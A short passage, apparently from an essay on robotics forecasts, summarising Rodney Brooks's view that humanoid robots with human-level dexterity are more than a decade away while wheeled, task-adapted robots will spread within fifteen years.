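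The "not soon" part of the test is also stronger for full human dexterity than for useful manual work. Brooks thinks the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away, which would put it after 2035. The long record of failure and the lack of touch data make a long wait likely for dexterity equal to a person's. But robots already do jobs that people can rearrange to suit a gripper, and Brooks expects many more robots within fifteen years. He thinks most will have wheels and some will have one arm or three, but that people will still call them humanoids.
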